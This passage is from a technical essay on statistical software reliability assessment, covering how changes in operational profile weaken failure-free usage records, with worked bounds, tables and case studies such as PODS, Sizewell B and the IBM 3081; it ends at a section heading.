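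An operating system carries information over between tasks, so the only plausible demand is a whole session, meaning everything that reaches the system between start-up and shutdown, in order and with its timing. If the system receives 100 inputs a second and each can take ten values, there are 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible one-hour sessions. The client's logs would contain 100 million sessions, almost certainly all different. A session that includes today's date can never happen again, so analysts would at least have to replace the recorded clock times with relative ones.

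Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the new use would have an identical distribution only if exactly the sessions in the logs occurred again, and they cannot see how anyone could show that they will. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, judges it nearly infeasible to establish an operating system's reliability this way.

The logged sessions are only a sample from the operational profile. If somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times, the next 1,000 tosses will almost certainly give a different sequence, because there are about 10³⁰¹ possibilities, but they will have the same distribution. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini define statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces test cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use. The process does not have to produce the same cases.

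The assessor cannot tell whether two operational profiles are identical by comparing logs, because no two logs will have sessions in common, even if both come from the same customer. The assessor has to compare something coarser, such as the number of programs running at once or the rate of disk requests. These summaries are useful only if they include whatever makes the system fail.

### Which differences matter

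Graydon's *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), part of a mailing-list discussion of Ladkin's sensor paper, described a proven-in-use claim as an argument by analogy. The program worked in one situation, another situation is like it, and so the program will work there too. Graydon had heard some philosophers call all such arguments fallacious, because they hold only under the right definition of "like". Anyone who knew that definition could drop the analogy and argue directly that the program works under certain conditions and the new site meets them. Graydon doubted that engineers know the right conditions for many software systems.

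The philosophers' objection goes too far in this case. A direct argument would have two premises, that the pfd is below q whenever demands follow a certain profile and that demands at the new site follow that profile. Engineers still need the usage history to support the first premise. But Graydon's doubt applies fully to the second, because somebody has to decide which features of the two sites to compare and justify the choice.

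Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, shows how such a justification might go. A company makes coins for tossing and has tested them indoors, in summer, during office hours. A customer wants to toss them in a beer garden on winter evenings. The time of day has no plausible effect on a toss, but temperature might, because it changes the size of the coin and the density of the air. Humidity and wind might also have an effect. At most, the company can list all the circumstances it believes make a difference and promise customers the same results if those circumstances match the ones in its tests.

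This makes the demand for identity much less severe, because the two uses need to match only in the circumstances that affect the result. Ladkin had already reasoned this way in the sensor story. After the failures, the supplier repairs the software and sells 100 repaired sensors to other hot plants, where they run for half a million hours without failing. When another hot plant wants one, Ladkin infers from its "similar environment" that the distribution of inputs is identical.

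We know from physics what can affect a coin, but it is much harder to list everything that can affect software. Even the developer may not know every input, as with the program that stopped when assessors jammed GPS. Ladkin cites a similar case, from a 2015 book by Hobbs, in which a ship's radar failed under jamming because a small component used GPS for timing. The manufacturer said that the radar didn't use GPS, and an assessor who trusted this would have left GPS reception out of the comparison between two sites.

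Bishop (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, agreed that it is tricky to show that two environments are the same, and thought it unclear whether anything could be claimed if they differ. The next day, Bishop mentioned earlier work that allows a partial answer. If its assumptions hold, a radically different profile can raise the failure rate massively, but the result is fairly insensitive to the profile if testers have deliberately covered the program's branches evenly. Good evidence about every part of a program therefore reduces the need for future use to resemble past use.

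Being too strict can also rule out software with a good record. Ladkin describes a colleague, Michael, whose company makes sensors that have had no software-related failures in decades. The company developed them before IEC 61508 existed, so they do not meet its rules for developing software. Rewriting the software to meet the standard would replace a program with a long record by one with almost none. Ladkin thinks the sensible course is surely to use the existing sensors in the new application.

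This is hard to reconcile with the invented sensor that failed every two weeks, which also had a good record and a new application. Michael's case is stronger if the new application resembles the old ones in everything that affects the software, but an assessor can't tell that from the length of the record. If an assessor rejects the old software because the match is imperfect, the rewritten software should have to meet the same target on its own evidence.

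### Daniels and Tudor and their critics

Daniels and Tudor published their attack on software reliability statistics in January 2022. They agree with Ladkin and Littlewood that the method requires an identical operational profile, and list this as one of its severe limitations. They also accept that a constant probability of failure may be a fair assumption for some programs, such as a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. The two sides disagree about whether the assumption is fair for most other software, and about whether examples like the overflowing counter and the missed leap day show that the method itself is flawed.

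In a published reply from July 2022, Ladkin argues that these examples break the method's conditions. Before applying the formula, an engineer has to define a trial, including its starting state. If the program resets its counter before each trial, the counter never overflows; otherwise, the formula does not apply.

Ladkin argues that the leap-day program's history cannot justify high confidence in how it will behave on any future date, because the date is one of its inputs. The usual remedy is to separate the part of the program that uses the date and analyse its code, then apply statistics to the rest. Ladkin admits that this separation may not succeed.

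In May 2022, Littlewood and Strigini's *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* called the leap-day example a textbook mistake. An assessor needs a proper sample of all the dates on which the program will run. A usage history can't supply one, but testers can set the computer's clock forward.

Suppose a program fails only on 29 February, and testers run it on 1,000 dates chosen at random from a four-year cycle of 1,461 days. There is about an even chance that they miss 29 February and see no failures. That result would support the claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.003. The claim is correct even though the testers missed the fault, because the true pfd is 1 in 1,461, or about 0.0007. However, somebody who needs the program to work on every date needs more than a statistical test.

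Daniels and Tudor also argue that hidden features such as the Excel flight simulator undermine the statistics. Ladkin answers that if the inputs that trigger these features arrive at random, the usual models already include the resulting failures. This is true if the inputs arrive as often in the recorded use as in the new use. Ladkin's answer does not help the buyer in the maintenance-mode example, where the recorded use contains no triggering inputs.

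These replies succeed in defending the mathematics, since a formula is not wrong merely because it gives a bad answer when somebody ignores its assumptions. But Daniels and Tudor's examples show that a long, failure-free record may not reveal that an assumption is false. An assessor who doesn't know that a program reads the date has no reason to test future dates or to separate the code that uses them. Ladkin accepts that unrecognised inputs make the results misleading, and says that every evaluation must deal with the problem. Daniels and Tudor do not appear to have answered either reply in print.

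Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, took neither side. In *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, a mailing-list thread about the paper, he argued that nobody knows which statistical techniques suit software, because nobody has the data to show what happens in the real world: "It's opinions all the way down" (Jones, 2022). Ladkin (2022) replied in the thread that a question can have a factual answer even when people disagree about it. As an example, Ladkin said that a company can't collect ten years of data from its customers' Linux systems, put the total into a formula and advertise the result as SIL 4. Daniels and Tudor would probably agree.

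Jones is right that this debate has little data. The examples of the temperature sensor, the buyer who triggers maintenance mode, the counter and the leap-day program are all invented. Littlewood and Strigini point out that Daniels and Tudor cite no real case of an assessor making the leap-day mistake.

Jones (2022) also objected, in *Two Preprints*, that each coding mistake is likely to have its own probability of causing a failure. This is true, but it does not affect the formula for a failure-free record, which uses only the overall pfd. A change of profile is a bigger problem, because it can make one mistake much more likely to cause a failure while hardly affecting another.

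Littlewood and Strigini also give a real case where they think the conditions hold. A reactor protection system may go a year between demands, so one demand is unlikely to affect the next. They write that statistical testing eventually demonstrated, with high confidence, that the protection software at Sizewell B met its target of 10⁻³. In Littlewood's account from 2000, that figure still rested on expert judgement. However, engineers can choose the profile in testing, so this evidence does not show that a usage history from one plant would support a claim about another.

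Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on good development methods, including mathematical proofs about the code. As evidence that good methods are enough, they cite the record of airliner software developed under DO-178B, an aviation industry standard, and its successor. In nearly 30 years, they say, no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because such software failed to meet its requirements. (They attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to unsafe requirements, which the software followed correctly.)

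Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument too, though a vague one. To use it for a new aircraft, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that past systems achieved the required reliability, and that following the standard was the reason. They would also need to show that the new software resembles the old software in whatever made it safe, so even their alternative depends on a judgement of similarity.

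## How a change in the mix of demands changes the reliability claim

An assessor who knows only that 10% of future demands will be of new kinds has to allow for the program failing on all of them. But most records show how many demands of each class the program has already received, and the assessor can use these counts to calculate how much a change in the mix weakens the claim.

Suppose that every possible demand belongs to exactly one of m classes. For a reactor protection system, the classes might be the different incidents that require a shutdown. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the demands in some use, and the program fails on a fraction qᵢ of the demands in that class, then the program's pfd in that use is

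Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

The overall pfd is the average of the class pfds, weighted by the operational profile. For the billing program, only refunds contribute, so the overall pfd is 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ at Shop A and 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ at Shop B.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with much higher failure rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored 90.9% on an easy set of reading questions and 55.2% on a hard set. A user who asks nine easy questions for every hard one would get wrong answers about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them about 41% of the time.

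An assessor who knew every class pfd qᵢ could calculate the pfd for any profile without further evidence. But a failure-free record only rules out combinations of qᵢ values that would probably have caused a failure by now.

### The worst case that a clean record allows

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out the highest pfd that such a record still allows in a new use. Suppose the record contains nᵢ demands of each class i and N demands in total, all independent and all successful. The probability of such a record is

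(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ.

As with the formula for a single pfd, the assessor rules out any combination of class pfds that makes this probability less than α. The confidence bound for the new use is the largest value of Σ pᵢqᵢ among the remaining combinations.

A computer can find this maximum, but an approximation shows more clearly what it depends on. Since 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), every combination that remains must satisfy

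Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α).

The left side is the expected number of failures in the record. At 95% confidence, the right side is about 3.0, so the assessor needs to consider only programs that would be expected to fail three times or fewer in the record.

Now suppose that all three expected failures belong to class k. Its pfd is then 3/nₖ, which contributes 3pₖ/nₖ to the pfd in the new use. Dividing the three failures among several classes gives an average of such terms, and an average can't exceed the largest term. Therefore

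Q ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

The formula is too pessimistic if the worst class has fewer than three demands in the record (or five at 99% confidence), because it may then give that class a pfd above 1. In that case, the assessor can set the pfd to 1 and assign the remaining expected failures to the next-worst class.

If p̂ᵢ is the share of class i in the record, then nᵢ = Np̂ᵢ, and the bound becomes

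S × ln(1/α)/N, where S = max(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ).

S is the factor by which the bound grows when the profile changes. If the mix stays the same, the ratio of new share to old share is 1 for every class, and the bound is unchanged. S can't be less than 1, because the shares add up to 1 in both uses and so can't all fall. By this method, no change in the mix can improve a claim, even if the new use is safer. The record contains no failures to show which class is weak, so the assessor has to assume it is the class whose share grew by the largest factor.

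Bishop and Povyakalo also interpret the result as a loss of evidence, in which only N/S tests remain relevant. N/S is the size of the largest sample with the new mix that an assessor could pick from the record. To get this sample, the assessor would keep every test of the worst class and discard tests of the other classes until the proportions were right.

Suppose the billing program has processed 10,000 transactions at Shop A without failure, and one was a refund. At 95% confidence, this record supports an upper bound of 0.0003 on the pfd at Shop A. Refunds are 100 times as common at Shop B. Adjusting for this reduces the record to the equivalent of 100 transactions and raises the bound to 0.03. (The exact bound is 0.0095; the approximation is inaccurate with only one refund.) Shop B's true pfd is 0.001, which is more than three times Shop A's bound but well below the adjusted bound.

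### Five classes and 3,000 tests

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the method with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes. If the new use has the same mix as the tests, the 95% bound is about 0.001. They then move 0.1 of the probability from class 5 to class 3, which had only six tests:

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in new use | Ratio | Tests still relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
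| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | | 58.8 |

The scale factor is 51, so the approximate bound is 0.051. The exact bound is 0.040, because a program that fails on 39% of class 3 demands would have a 5% chance of passing all six tests, and in the new use it would fail on 0.102 × 0.39 = 0.040 of all demands.

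An assessor who ignored the classes and added the change of 0.1 to the old bound would get 0.101, so even six tests provide useful information. But the new bound depends much more on which class grows than on how much probability moves. If the same 0.1 moved from class 5 to class 4, which had 720 tests, the bound would rise only to 0.0014.

### Classes with no tests

If a class has no tests, pᵢ/nᵢ is infinite and the formula no longer works, but the reasoning behind it still applies. The program could fail on every demand in that class and the record would be just as likely, so the assessor has to assume that it does. The bound is then at least that class's share of future demands, however long the record is.

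For example, suppose 1% of demands in the new use belong to a sixth class, which the 3,000 tests did not include. The bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. Another million tests of the original five classes would lower it only to about 0.01. But 30 successful tests of the sixth class would bring it back to about 0.001, because 0.01/30 equals 1/3,000.

An unseen class can therefore take little effort to deal with once somebody has identified it. But the assessor can't use the formula to identify it, because the list of classes and their shares in the new use are inputs the assessor has to supply.

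### Extra tests as insurance

Testers who are unsure of the profile can use the same arithmetic to prepare for a change in it. If the share of a class might be Δp higher than expected, they can run N × Δp extra tests of that class. These tests keep the bound from rising if the class becomes more common, and they are surplus and leave the bound unchanged if the profile turns out as expected.

In the five-class example, guarding against a shift of 0.1 to one class takes 300 extra tests of that class. If the testers run all 300 on class 3 and the 0.1 goes to class 3, the bound stays at 0.001 instead of rising to 0.040. But if the 0.1 goes to class 1, the bound rises to about 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.0022, but their formula gives 0.0023.) To keep the bound from rising above 0.001 wherever the 0.1 goes, the testers need 300 extra tests of every class, 1,500 in total.

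Rare classes of demand need extra tests most. If engineers estimate that an incident accounts for one demand in a million, but it might account for one in 10,000, the bound could grow a hundredfold. Guarding against this often takes relatively few extra tests. A claim of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence requires about 4,600 tests. If there are also 50 very rare classes, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest giving each at least five tests, which adds no more than 250. Each rare class could then grow to about one demand in 900 without weakening the claim.

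Engineers need many more tests to allow for a change in the profile when they know very little about it. If they know only that none of 50 classes will exceed 10% of demands, each class needs about 460 tests to support the same claim, or 23,000 in total. If any class might make up all of the demands, each needs the full 4,600, or 230,000 in total. By comparison, engineers tested the protection software at Sizewell B with 5,000 simulated demands.

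If a usage history lacks some classes of demand, the supplier can test the same version of the program on those classes. The assessor can count these tests together with the history if the test demands are realistic examples of their class and an oracle checks the results.

### Importance weighting

Statisticians call the ratio pᵢ/p̂ᵢ an importance weight and use such weights to estimate an average for one distribution from a sample of another. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) describes the basic method, which multiplies each observation by the ratio of its probability under the distribution of interest to its probability under the sampled distribution, then averages the results.

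Suppose testers run the billing program on 500 refunds and 500 other transactions, and it fails on 50 of the refunds. Refunds make up half of the tests but only 1% of Shop B's transactions, so each refund has a weight of 0.02. The estimated pfd for Shop B is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.001, which is correct. Zhao points out that testers can use this method to concentrate on cases that are likely to fail and still get an unbiased estimate for actual use.

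If the record contains no failures, the weighted estimate is zero for every profile, so it does not reflect how the new use differs from the old. The weights can still help show how much evidence the record provides about the new use. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) describes effective sample size as the number of observations drawn directly from the distribution of interest that would be equivalent to the weighted sample. With weights pᵢ/p̂ᵢ, the usual formula is N/Σ(pᵢ²/p̂ᵢ), which gives 498 for the five-class example.

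*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) mentions an alternative, which is to scale the weights so that they add up to 1 and then divide 1 by the largest. For a usage history, the result equals N/S, which is 59 in the example. Unlike the usual formula, which averages over all the classes, N/S depends only on the worst class, which is the one that limits a safety claim based on a clean record.

This difference is behind a disagreement over a formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, a German computer scientist, who gives the bound for a new profile as ln(1/α) × Σ(pᵢ²/nᵢ). This is the ordinary bound with the usual effective sample size in place of N. In the five-class example it comes to 0.006. But the program that fails on 39% of class 3 demands has a pfd of 0.04 in the new use and still has a 5% chance of passing every test. Bishop and Povyakalo are therefore right that Ehrenberger's formula can be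 too optimistic. (They give its result as 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor ln 20.)

### Execution paths

People define demand classes from their view of the program's surroundings, and they may miss distinctions that matter inside the program. Ehrenberger (2014), in *Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile*, uses execution paths instead. A path is the sequence of statements that the program runs from start to finish. Two demands on the same path at least run the same code, and the program can count paths automatically.

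In Ehrenberger's example, a program with four paths has run 30,000 times without failure, which supports an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on its probability of failure on demand (pfd) at 95% confidence. The fourth path was used in 3,000 of these runs (10%) but will be used in 80% of runs in the new use. Ehrenberger gives the new bound as 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, although Ehrenberger's formula gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives 8 × 10⁻⁴. The results are close because a single path dominates the new use.

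Real programs have thousands or millions of paths, but storing a count for each is feasible because a well-organised search tree can find one path among a million in about 20 steps. Knowing how often each path will run at the new site is harder. Ehrenberger suggests simulating the new use on the same software, but if the simulation is realistic and somebody can check the outputs, its runs are already direct evidence about the new use. In the worst case, errors of 20% in the new frequencies could double the bound. Ehrenberger says the effort always produces "a warm feeling" but only sometimes a number, and thinks it is worthwhile only for safety applications.

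### Code segments and "fair" testing

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), which Bishop mentioned in the 2013 mailing-list discussion, uses smaller pieces of code. It divides a program into segments, which are stretches of code without branches, and counts how often each one runs per test.

The method starts from a different kind of bound, which allows failures during testing as long as developers fix each fault when it first causes one. Suppose a fault makes the program fail with probability f on each test. The probability that the fault survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next is (1 − f)^T × f. This probability is greatest when f = 1/(T + 1), because a larger fault is less likely to survive the T tests and a smaller one is less likely to cause a failure on the next. It is always less than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If a program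 had 12 faults before testing, the probability that it fails on the test after the first 10,000 is therefore less than 12/(10,000e), or about 0.00044. The assessor has to estimate the number of faults, but not how likely each one is to cause a failure.

If a segment runs twice as often in the new use, Bishop assumes that a fault in it causes failures twice as often. Bishop also assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. The scale factor is then the average of the segments' ratios of new to old execution rates, weighted by their length. In the following example, each segment has ten lines, and the program always runs the root and then one of the branches:

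| Segment | Runs per test | Runs per demand in new use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Branch 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |

The average of the three ratios is 17.2. This is an average over the places where a fault might be. If the program's only fault is in Branch 2, its failure rate rises by a factor of 50. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, which they also apply to code segments, uses this highest ratio. (For systems that are difficult to test as a whole, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive a bound from failure-free tests of the components.)

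If testers instead run each branch half the time, the two branch ratios add up to 2 whatever the split in the new use, and the scale factor is exactly 1. Bishop calls this a "fair" test profile. In a larger program with only simple branches, testers can achieve it by sending runs down each branch in proportion to the amount of code beyond it. A branch leading to 30 lines and one leading to 140 would get 3/17 and 14/17 of the runs.

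Real programs rarely permit this. A new use may repeat a loop more often, which raises the execution rate of everything inside it. Choices in the code also depend on one another. For example, no set of tests can make a variable exceed 10 half the time and exceed 20 90% of the time. But testers can improve the balance by testing neglected segments separately. In the three-segment program, 10,000 uneven tests would run Branch 2 only 100 times. Running Branch 2 separately another 4,900 times would reduce the scale factor from 17.2 to about 0.8.

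The method also gives a finite answer for a segment of code that never ran during testing. The assessor multiplies the estimated number of faults in the program by the segment's share of the code to get the expected number of faults in the segment, then multiplies that by how often the segment will run. This is less pessimistic than assuming that an untested class always fails, but it depends entirely on the estimated number of faults in the program.

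### PODS and PREPRO

Bishop tried the method on two programs with known faults. One was a reactor shutdown program from an experiment called PODS, which calculates reactor power from sensor readings and decides whether to trip the reactor. It had 12 known faults. Bishop ran it 10,000 times with each of three sets of random inputs: "uniform" inputs spread evenly over the permitted range, "normal" inputs concentrated in the middle, and "inverse normal" inputs concentrated at the extremes. The execution rates gave these scale factors:

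| Inputs in use | After uniform testing | After inverse normal testing | After normal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 3.2 | 115 |
| Inverse normal | 1.2 | 1 | 346 |
| Normal | 0.9 | 6.2 | 1 |

Much of the program's code checks for readings near the limits, and normal inputs seldom run it. Six of the 140 segments that could run never did under normal inputs. A history of ordinary readings is therefore weak evidence of how the program handles extreme ones, while a history of evenly spread readings is good evidence of how it handles either kind.

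Bishop also calculated a maximum scale factor for any new use by assuming that every segment runs as often as it can. The maximum was 6.6 after uniform testing, 10 after inverse normal testing and 1,059 after normal testing. Test inputs weighted slightly towards the extremes gave the lowest maximum, 5.

These factors are predictions from execution rates. To check them, Bishop measured how often each of the 12 faults caused failures under each set of inputs, then calculated what the average failure rate would be if testers fixed faults for some time and the inputs then changed. The failure rate rose sharply after a change from normal to uniform inputs, though it stayed below the rescaled bound, and it fell after the opposite change.

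The other program, PREPRO, came from the European Space Agency and had 28 known faults. It reads descriptions of antenna arrays and calculates their performance. Bishop used two mixes of antenna features, and the predicted scale factor was 1.1 for switching from one to the other and 3.8 for switching back. The failure rates again stayed below the rescaled bounds. The failure rate fell for the switch with the factor of 1.1.

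These results modestly support the method. They come from only two programs, and the original bound is already cautious because it assumes every fault has the worst-case size. The failure rate could therefore stay below the rescaled bound even if the scale factor were somewhat too low.

Bishop considers cases where the assumptions are wrong. A fault may affect many segments, for instance by giving a variable the wrong starting value, but its scale factor should then be close to the average. Faults may also be more common in complicated code. That matters only if the faults are concentrated in the segments whose use grows most, which could easily happen because code that rarely runs in testing has had fewer chances to reveal its faults.

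### Changes within a class

All of these methods assume that the program is as likely to fail on a given class, path or segment in the new use as it was in the old. Bishop concedes that a fault's failure rate can change even if every segment runs as often as before, because more of the values reaching the faulty segment may trigger the fault. Ehrenberger requires the data on each path to be similar in both uses, and recommends dividing the path if they are not.

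The scale factor can be badly wrong, as the earlier example of the call-forwarding service Fone Follower shows. Each operation made up the same share of demands in both regions, so the scale factor between them is 1, but the probability of failure on demand was 30 times as high in the region that sent more of its faxes abroad.

Ladkin's temperature sensor breaks the assumption in a less obvious way. For software that runs continuously, Bishop and Povyakalo replace the number of tests with hours of operation. The old sensors had about 500 hours in extreme heat, and the new one spends about 17% of its time there. The formula therefore gives a failure rate of no more than 3 × 0.17/500, or about one failure in 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. In Ladkin's story, the sensor fails about once in 336 hours. The formula underestimated the risk because the restarts and the different chips meant that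 the old hours in heat were not comparable. It would still have led the assessor to reject the sensor.

Assessors can divide the classes more finely so that the demands in each are more alike, but each class then has fewer tests. If 3,000 random tests fall into 1,000 equally likely classes, about 50 classes will by chance have no tests. The formula would then greatly weaken the claim even if the use had not changed.

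Dividing demands into fine classes may not be enough. Zhao contrasts a calculator, which can treat "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum, with language models, which may answer differently when the wording or layout of a question changes. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor who counts all versions of a prompt as one class also needs to know how often users write each version.

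The record must also be detailed enough to show how the program behaved. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. They show that if the log records failures without their type, the assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the data conservatively. They also consider narrow "slices" of driving, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. Even within a slice, successive decisions may affect one another, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

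### Estimating the faults that remain

*Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* (Wohlin, 1995) proposes using estimates of the faults still in a program to predict how a new profile would change the program's reliability. Before testing, developers estimate how many faults each part contains, perhaps from the complexity of the code or by having several people inspect it independently. If two inspectors find ten faults each and five are the same, there are probably about 20 in total. During testing, the developers record which part each discovered fault was in, how long each part takes to run, and how likely a fault is to cause a failure when its part runs. They then simulate the new use with a Markov chain to estimate how often the remaining faults would cause failures.

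Wohlin's example is a telephone system with four services and an estimated 15 faults. Testers find and correct seven, which leaves eight. The system must run for an average of 50 time units between failures, which it does under the old profile. In a simulation of the new profile, the first seven intervals between failures are 10.25, 1, 6.5, 20, 30, 27 and 75.75 time units. Only one is longer than 50, so the developers should do more testing before the use changes.

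With this method, developers get a warning in advance and can see which services need attention. But the prediction depends on guesses about faults that nobody has found. Developers also have to estimate how easily those faults cause failures based on the faults they did find, which were probably easier to trigger. Wohlin says only experience can show whether the method predicts the reliability users would see.

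If developers already have a Markov chain model of the system, they may not need a simulation to see how sensitive the predicted reliability is to changes in usage. In *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, Weyns and Runeson (2007) calculate how uncertainty about many separate parts of the usage profile affects the prediction.

### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods can include an assessor's doubts about the profile in the calculation. In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) describe a two-stage method for software whose true profile differs from the tested one or changes continuously. They applied it to invented examples and to real web services. Like the methods based on demand classes, the method requires information about how to divide the inputs.

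*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much an assessor can conclude from believing only that the new use is probably no worse than the old. In its example, a driverless car has driven in a city in winter without failure and will drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of its driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the probability of failure per scenario is no higher in summer. The assessor also starts out 80% confident, for each season, that this probability is at most 10⁻⁴.

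Many prior beliefs fit these statements, so the method uses the one that gives the least confidence that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of this claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would have. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

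Under Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, far more of the winter record would count. If the only two classes are difficult and ordinary scenarios, the largest ratio is 0.91/0.86, so about 945 of the 1,000 winter scenarios remain relevant. That figure is correct only if the car handles each class as well in summer as in winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do not assume this, but they need a justified figure for the assessor's belief. A drop in difficult scenarios is good evidence for that belief only if those are the scenarios in which the car fails. If it failed mainly around cyclists, who might be more common in summer, the new use could be worse.

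Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, address doubts about whether test results are independent. In their model, a success or failure on one demand may make the same result more likely on the next. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the one before. A program with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 then has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

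Salako and Zhao consider assessors who think there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴ rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero. This happens because even a fairly reliable program should fail at some point in a very long series of independent tests. If it never does, a more likely explanation may be that the tests were unrepresentatively easy or that the oracle missed the failures. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results suggesting that the fall may be much less severe if the assessor also thinks the program might have no faults.

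This gives assessors a reason to distrust a very long record of nearly identical demands. But the model uses the same pfd for every demand, so it cannot represent a change of profile. An assessor would still have to adjust for the new mix separately.

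## The ways in which use can change

An assessor who wants to adjust a claim for a new mix of demands has to predict that mix, and how accurate the prediction can be depends on what is causing the change. A program's usage history is a far better guide to how demands will change in a busy season than to how a criminal will change them.

Let p(x) be the probability of demand x in the old use and p′(x) its probability in the new use. A profile shift is any difference between p and p′.

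| Kind of shift | Definition | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| New proportions | Every demand that can occur in the new use could also occur in the old, but some probabilities differ | Light and heavy load on a mainframe |
| New demands | For some x, p(x) = 0 but p′(x) > 0 | The first use of a 21st input in a security program |
| Changed environment | p′ differs from p because the physical surroundings, the computer or its other programs differ | The Ariane 5 rocket; other applications on a PC |
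| Different users | p is an average over groups of users, and the groups or their shares change | Testers and buyers of Windows Vista |
| Deliberate search | Somebody chooses x because they expect the program to fail on it | The Morris worm |

Every change in how software is used either alters the proportions of familiar demands or introduces new ones. Environments, users and attackers can each cause either kind of change.

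### When the right answer changes

A profile shift can change the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by making the demands on which the program fails more or less common. A change in what counts as a correct response changes which demands the program fails on.

Suppose the billing program adds sales tax at 20%, and the government raises the rate to 21%. The next day, the program gets every taxable sale wrong, although its code and its demands haven't changed and the scale factor is still 1. An assessor has to compare the old and new requirements to catch this problem.

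Users can also differ in what they accept. *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2011) explains that Microsoft's Windows team counts an application as hung if it doesn't respond to the user for at least five seconds and the user then closes it. A six-second freeze therefore counts as a failure if an impatient user closes the application, but not if a patient user waits, even if both made the same demand.

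### Heavy load on a mainframe

Rossetti and Iyer (1982), in *Software Related Failures on the IBM 3081*, studied a computer at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center that about 150 people shared on a typical day. Between March 1981 and April 1982, it had 177 unplanned restarts, and staff investigated the cause of each. Software contributed to 108. Rossetti and Iyer matched each failure with the average workload in the hour before it. They also adjusted for how often each level of load occurred, so that a level would not look dangerous merely because it was common.

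Rossetti and Iyer found that software failures were more likely when the computer was doing a lot of interactive work, which they measured by such things as input and output operations and the operating system's overhead. They found no clear link between failures and how busy the processor was, though the processor was almost fully busy most of the time.

Heavy interactive use produces situations that seldom occur otherwise. One component failed when more than 250 people had logged on, because its table had room for only 250. Another time, someone paused for a long time between typing a user name and a password. Meanwhile, other people changed their passwords, which altered the user directory, and the system crashed because the login process was still using the old version.

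To summarise the risk at load x, Rossetti and Iyer used a "load hazard",

z(x) = g(x)/(1 − G(x)),

where g(x) is the probability of a failure given load x, and G is the cumulative distribution of g. They found that the hazard rose steeply towards peak load. However, the denominator shrinks as x grows, so the hazard would rise even if load had no effect. If failures were equally likely at every load from 0 to 100, the hazard at 90 would be ten times the hazard at 0. The direction of the effect is more certain than its steepness, because g(x) itself was also higher at heavy interactive loads.

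The study covers one computer, and Rossetti and Iyer say that their analysis "is not proof in itself". The software was also improving, and the average time between software failures rose from 68 hours in the early months to 110 later. But this improvement can't explain the pattern, because peak loads were more common in the later months, when failures were rarer. Iyer and Rossetti later studied the IBM 3081 and concluded that measurements of software reliability are not representative unless they take workload into account (*Effect of system workload on operating system reliability*, 1985).

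An assessor can treat light and heavy load as separate demand classes. If heavy load made up 1% of the recorded hours and will make up 20% at a busier site, its scale factor is 20.

### Testers and buyers of Windows Vista

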